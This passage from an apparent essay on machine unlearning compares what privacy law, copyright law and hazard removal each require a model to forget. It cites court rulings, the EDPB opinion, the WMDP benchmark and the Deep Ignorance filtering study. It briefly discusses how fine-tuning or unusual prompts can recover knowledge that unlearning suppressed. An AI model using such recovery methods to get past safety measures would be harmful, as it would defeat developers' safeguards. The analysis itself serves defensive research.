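The EU's Court of Justice considered a question close to that of supporting facts in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required public servants and the heads of bodies that received public funds to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published data from these declarations online. The GDPR gives extra protection to certain sensitive data, including data about political opinions and sexual orientation. A declaration doesn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but it can name a spouse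 or partner.

According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the court held that this name counts as sensitive data because it can reveal sexual orientation through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The Advocate General, who advises the court, had taken the opposite view. The wording of Article 9 gives that view some support, since it covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, which could imply that the second category needs a more direct link. According to another law firm, Wiggin, the court rejected a reading that would treat the types of sensitive data differently.

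The ruling is good evidence that European law gives weight to inference, but it only partly supports deep unlearning. It decided how much protection the spouse's name deserves and did not settle what a developer must erase on request. The inference was also simpler than the one about Camila, because it requires only a spouse's name and a common assumption about marriage. Linking Camila to Wyatt also requires a second record, which doesn't mention her.

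That second record matters because Article 17 covers only data about the person who asks. "Camila's husband is Xavier" concerns Camila. "Wyatt's father is Xavier" concerns two other people, and relates to her only if the reader already knows about the marriage. So she has a much stronger claim to have the husband set removed than the father set. Data protection law therefore gives a fairly clear reason to choose between the two sets, which the theory of belief revision did not.

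The choice is still uncomfortable for Xavier, because the marriage is as much his personal data as hers, and removing it can also damage related facts. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs. If someone asks a developer to remove images of them, it is unclear whether the request covers family photos or pictures in which they appear in the background.

The earlier *Google Spain* ruling (2014) set a much narrower standard. A Spanish man complained that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the sale of his property to recover debts. The court held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name. The newspaper could keep its pages, and other searches could still find them.

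Under this standard, a language model could not name Wyatt when someone asks about Camila. It could presumably still name Camila when someone asks who Wyatt's mother is, because that question is about a different person. So the narrowest privacy standard doesn't require removing every restatement of a fact. A later ruling, in 2019, also limited the duty by place. Bogen and colleagues report that Google had to remove results only from the versions of its search engine for EU member states, and to take measures that at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching the links another way.

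A good reason not to apply the search standard directly is that a search engine points to pages that other people publish, while a developer may hold the information in the model's own parameters.

**Models that contain personal data.** The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered this possibility in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's regulator had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. The board answered that training may leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

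- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, against any means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any additional information the person asking may have. Statistically inferred data count too, even when inaccurate.

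This standard is very different from matching a retrained model. In the earlier example, matching allowed a model to name Wyatt 60% of the time, which is clearly not insignificant. The two standards measure different things, since a model can fail to be anonymous even if the developer hasn't refused anyone's erasure request. But a developer whose model matches the retrained one can't claim on that basis that the model holds no personal data about Camila.

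Because the opinion requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person, an average over 100 targets can't show that a model meets the standard. MUNCH filters a model's answers, so it could reduce what queries reveal but wouldn't prevent direct extraction from the parameters. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

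Considering only means reasonably likely to be used is a sensible way to limit deep unlearning. Asking a chatbot who Camila's husband is, and then who his children are, takes almost no effort. Only a particular neighbour would remember her remark about a baking prize and look up the winner. A developer could therefore block the first route and leave the second open. As models get better at combining facts, the retrained standard gives Camila less protection, while the EDPB's test requires the developer to do more.

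People who care about privacy don't all want the same protection. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if someone objects only to a developer using their data without consent, removing the data may be enough, and inferences from other people's properly processed data may not matter. California's regulators are stricter about inferences and treat them as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. Camila's complaint is closer to a concern about inferences, because she minds what people can find out.

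### Copyright

Copyright protects how an author expresses information, not the information itself. Article 9(2) of the TRIPS agreement, the main international treaty on trade and intellectual property, extends protection "to expressions and not to ideas". Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act similarly excludes ideas, concepts and discoveries. So if a newspaper reports that Wyatt won a baking prize, its publisher can object under copyright law to a model that reproduces the article, but not to one that only states who won.

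For ordinary factual works, then, a publisher has no claim on consequences or supporting facts, and its claim on restatements is narrower than Camila's. A model can state the same fact in new words or in German, but it can't freely output a close copy of the article or a translation of the whole text, since authors also control translations. The exact-text criterion of Jang and colleagues is the closest position in the literature to this standard, though it would miss a copy with a few words changed.

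A developer can't easily turn this into a precise test. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression, and Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula can answer that question. Context also matters, because a parody may lawfully use material that a plain copy may not. An unlearning method that stopped a model from producing either one would remove too much.

The rule about facts is harder to apply to fiction. General plots are free to use. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), a US appeals court allowed a film to share the outline of a play in which the children of quarrelling Jewish and Irish families marry. But US courts protect distinctive characters, and they have sometimes protected the details of an invented world. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the same court ruled against a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*.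 The publisher argued that it had used only facts about the show, but the court said the show's writers had made those facts up, so the book was copying their creative expression.

Much unlearning research uses the Harry Potter books. By the reasoning in *Castle Rock*, the name of Harry's owl is part of J. K. Rowling's expression, but that doesn't make each correct answer an infringement. The trivia book in that case took hundreds of details, and a single detail in a conversation or a review is unlikely to be a problem. Benchmarks built on the Harry Potter books count every right answer as a failure to forget, so they measure whether a model has lost the subject, which is a much stronger requirement than copyright imposes.

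Latent information also matters more for characters than for ordinary facts. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images, can still produce recognizable pictures of Mickey Mouse. This is apparently because people licensed their own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. These photographs are similar to supporting facts, so removing the unlicensed images doesn't guarantee that the protected character is gone.

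In copyright, the retrained reference model has a role as evidence that it doesn't have in privacy. Independent creation is a defence, so a developer might argue that a model trained without the plaintiff's work would have produced the same output. If the argument worked, matching the reference would be a legal defence. Bogen and colleagues consider it tempting but wrong. The training data may contain other copies of the work, or works based on it, so the retrained model may not be independent. The opposite argument, that the output changes when the work is missing, is also weak, because two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently.

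On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one inside the model when it memorized the lyrics and another when it delivered them to users. The court held that the copyright exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

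The court based its decision on the model's outputs. Simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters (translation from Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and that it didn't need to settle how memorization works. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

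If the ruling stands, an output filter isn't enough, because the model itself contains the copy. A developer would have to remove the lyrics, or at least change the parameters so that the model no longer outputs them. It is unclear how thorough that change would have to be. Existing methods often leave a text recoverable through unusual prompts or further training, and the court didn't have to decide whether lyrics that only an expert attack can recover are still fixed in the model. The ruling doesn't support removing the model's knowledge of what the lyrics are about.

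Other courts have approached the question differently. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a US court didn't analyse whether a model's parameters are copies. Taylor Wessing notes that memorization mattered there only because outputs might harm the market for the books, and that the plaintiffs offered too little proof of this. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that an image generator that doesn't store the works isn't an infringing copy of them. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its purpose by treating an incidental effect of training as copying.

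His objection is strongest for works that a model has learned only in fragments. It is weaker for lyrics that the model recites on request, since a recording or a compressed file also stores a work in a form that nobody can read directly. The Munich ruling isn't final, however. Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

### Hazardous knowledge

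Hazard removal is meant to limit what a person could do with a model's help. Bogen and colleagues point out that this depends on what the user already knows as well as on the model. A model might explain part of a document that the user found elsewhere, or supply a harmless-looking detail that the user lacked. The target is therefore a capability rather than a fact, and no list of triples describes it completely.

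Hazard removal must cover every restatement of a dangerous detail, in every language, because users can easily translate an answer. It should also cover the detail's consequences if they give practical help. The supporting facts are the hardest to handle, because most of them belong to ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry course teaches enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, although a formula alone is far from enough to make one. Strict deep unlearning of those formulas would require a model to forget high school chemistry.

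Early work on hazard removal mostly used easier tests. The WMDP benchmark, from 2024, became the usual one, but its multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model could reason its way to an answer over many steps or with material the user supplies. Bogen and colleagues also cite work in which further training on harmless, unrelated text brought back abilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't help someone determined to cause harm.

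Partial removal of hazardous knowledge can still be worthwhile, because the task is in one way easier than protecting a secret. Someone carrying out a difficult project needs every step to work, whereas someone trying to learn a secret needs only one route that works.

Suppose a project has six independent steps, and someone working alone has a 50% chance of completing each one. Their chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If a model's help raises each step to 90%, the chance becomes 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Now suppose unlearning removes the model's help with two of the steps:

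$$0.9^4\times 0.5^2\approx 0.16$$

Removing a third of the help cut the chance of success from 53% to 16%. In the earlier example of ten independent clues to the name of Camila's child, removing two clues would lower the chance of recovery only from 89% to 83%. So a method that leaves many supporting facts in place may barely protect Camila but still be valuable for safety, if it removes help with the steps people find hardest.

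The figures are invented, and the argument is weaker when there are several ways to complete a step, because blocking one of them does little. A user who can already do every step but one gains the most from help with that step, and a developer can't know which step it is. The argument also applies only to help that people can't easily get elsewhere, so unlearning a fact that appears in every textbook protects nobody.

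A developer who trains a new model can leave hazardous documents out of the training data. This produces the retrained reference model directly, so there is nothing to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training.

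The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is much stronger evidence than a low benchmark score, because fine-tuning is how someone with a copy of the parameters would try to undo unlearning. It suggests that removing hazardous material before training works better than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool had retrieved it. Filtering removes what the model knows but leaves its ability to understand what it reads, as Shumailov and colleagues point out about removed concepts.

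The experiment also provides little evidence about latent information in stronger models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small and probably poor at working out missing steps from general science. A far more capable model trained on the same filtered text might reconstruct more of what the filter removed. The sensible test is to compare what people, including those with a search engine, can accomplish with and without the filtered model.

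Bogen and colleagues doubt that any change to a model can prevent misuse, because people can put harmless outputs to harmful use. This is a good reason not to rely on unlearning alone, but only a weak argument against using it to make the hardest steps of misuse harder. A developer can also filter prompts and answers, as long as people use the model through the developer's own service. Once the parameters are public, anyone can run the model without those filters.

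### One standard or several

The main argument for a single standard is that it would be harder to evade. If each purpose has its own test, a developer can classify a request under whichever test is easiest to pass, for example by treating Camila's complaint as a copyright complaint about a blog post's wording. A shared standard would also let outsiders compare methods. Some requests also involve more than one purpose. If Camila wrote a memoir and a model memorized it, she could object both to the copying and to what the passages reveal about her child.

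The retrained reference model is the best candidate for a shared standard, because it gives every request a definite target. But it falls short for privacy, copyright and hazard removal, because it may still name Wyatt, draw Mickey Mouse, or explain a dangerous document that a user pastes into the prompt. Deep unlearning would remove too much, including facts that copyright leaves free to everyone and much of basic science.

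Bogen and colleagues argue for several standards. They expect general claims about unlearning to be wrong because each area of law has its own details, so they recommend evaluating each method against a specific set of rules. They also expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than whether the result was perfect. What counts as reasonable will differ too, because blocking two of six steps in a dangerous project may achieve a lot, whereas closing all but one route to a person's secret does little to protect that person.

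The case for several standards is stronger, because the three purposes disagree about which facts are harmful in the first place.

| | Privacy | Copyright | Hazard removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Remove, including aliases and translations | Remove close copies and translations of protected text; new wordings of a fact can stay | Remove in every wording and language |
| Consequences | Remove if they concern the person and she has a ground to ask | Keep, except when a model reproduces an invented world in bulk | Remove if they give practical help |
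| Supporting facts | Remove if they make the inference easy, preferring facts about the person who asked | Keep, unless together they let the model recreate a protected work or character | Remove specialized facts behind the hardest steps; keep general science |
| What to measure | The chance that someone can learn this person's fact | How closely outputs resemble the protected work | How much more a user can accomplish with the model |

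A developer could apply different standards using the same tests. After every request, it could report direct recall, restatements, consequences, and how easily someone can infer the target. The purpose of the request would then determine which of these have to be low. For Camila's memoir, the developer would have to meet both the privacy and the copyright standards, so the model could no longer recite the passage or name her child in its own words, but it could still say that she had written a book.
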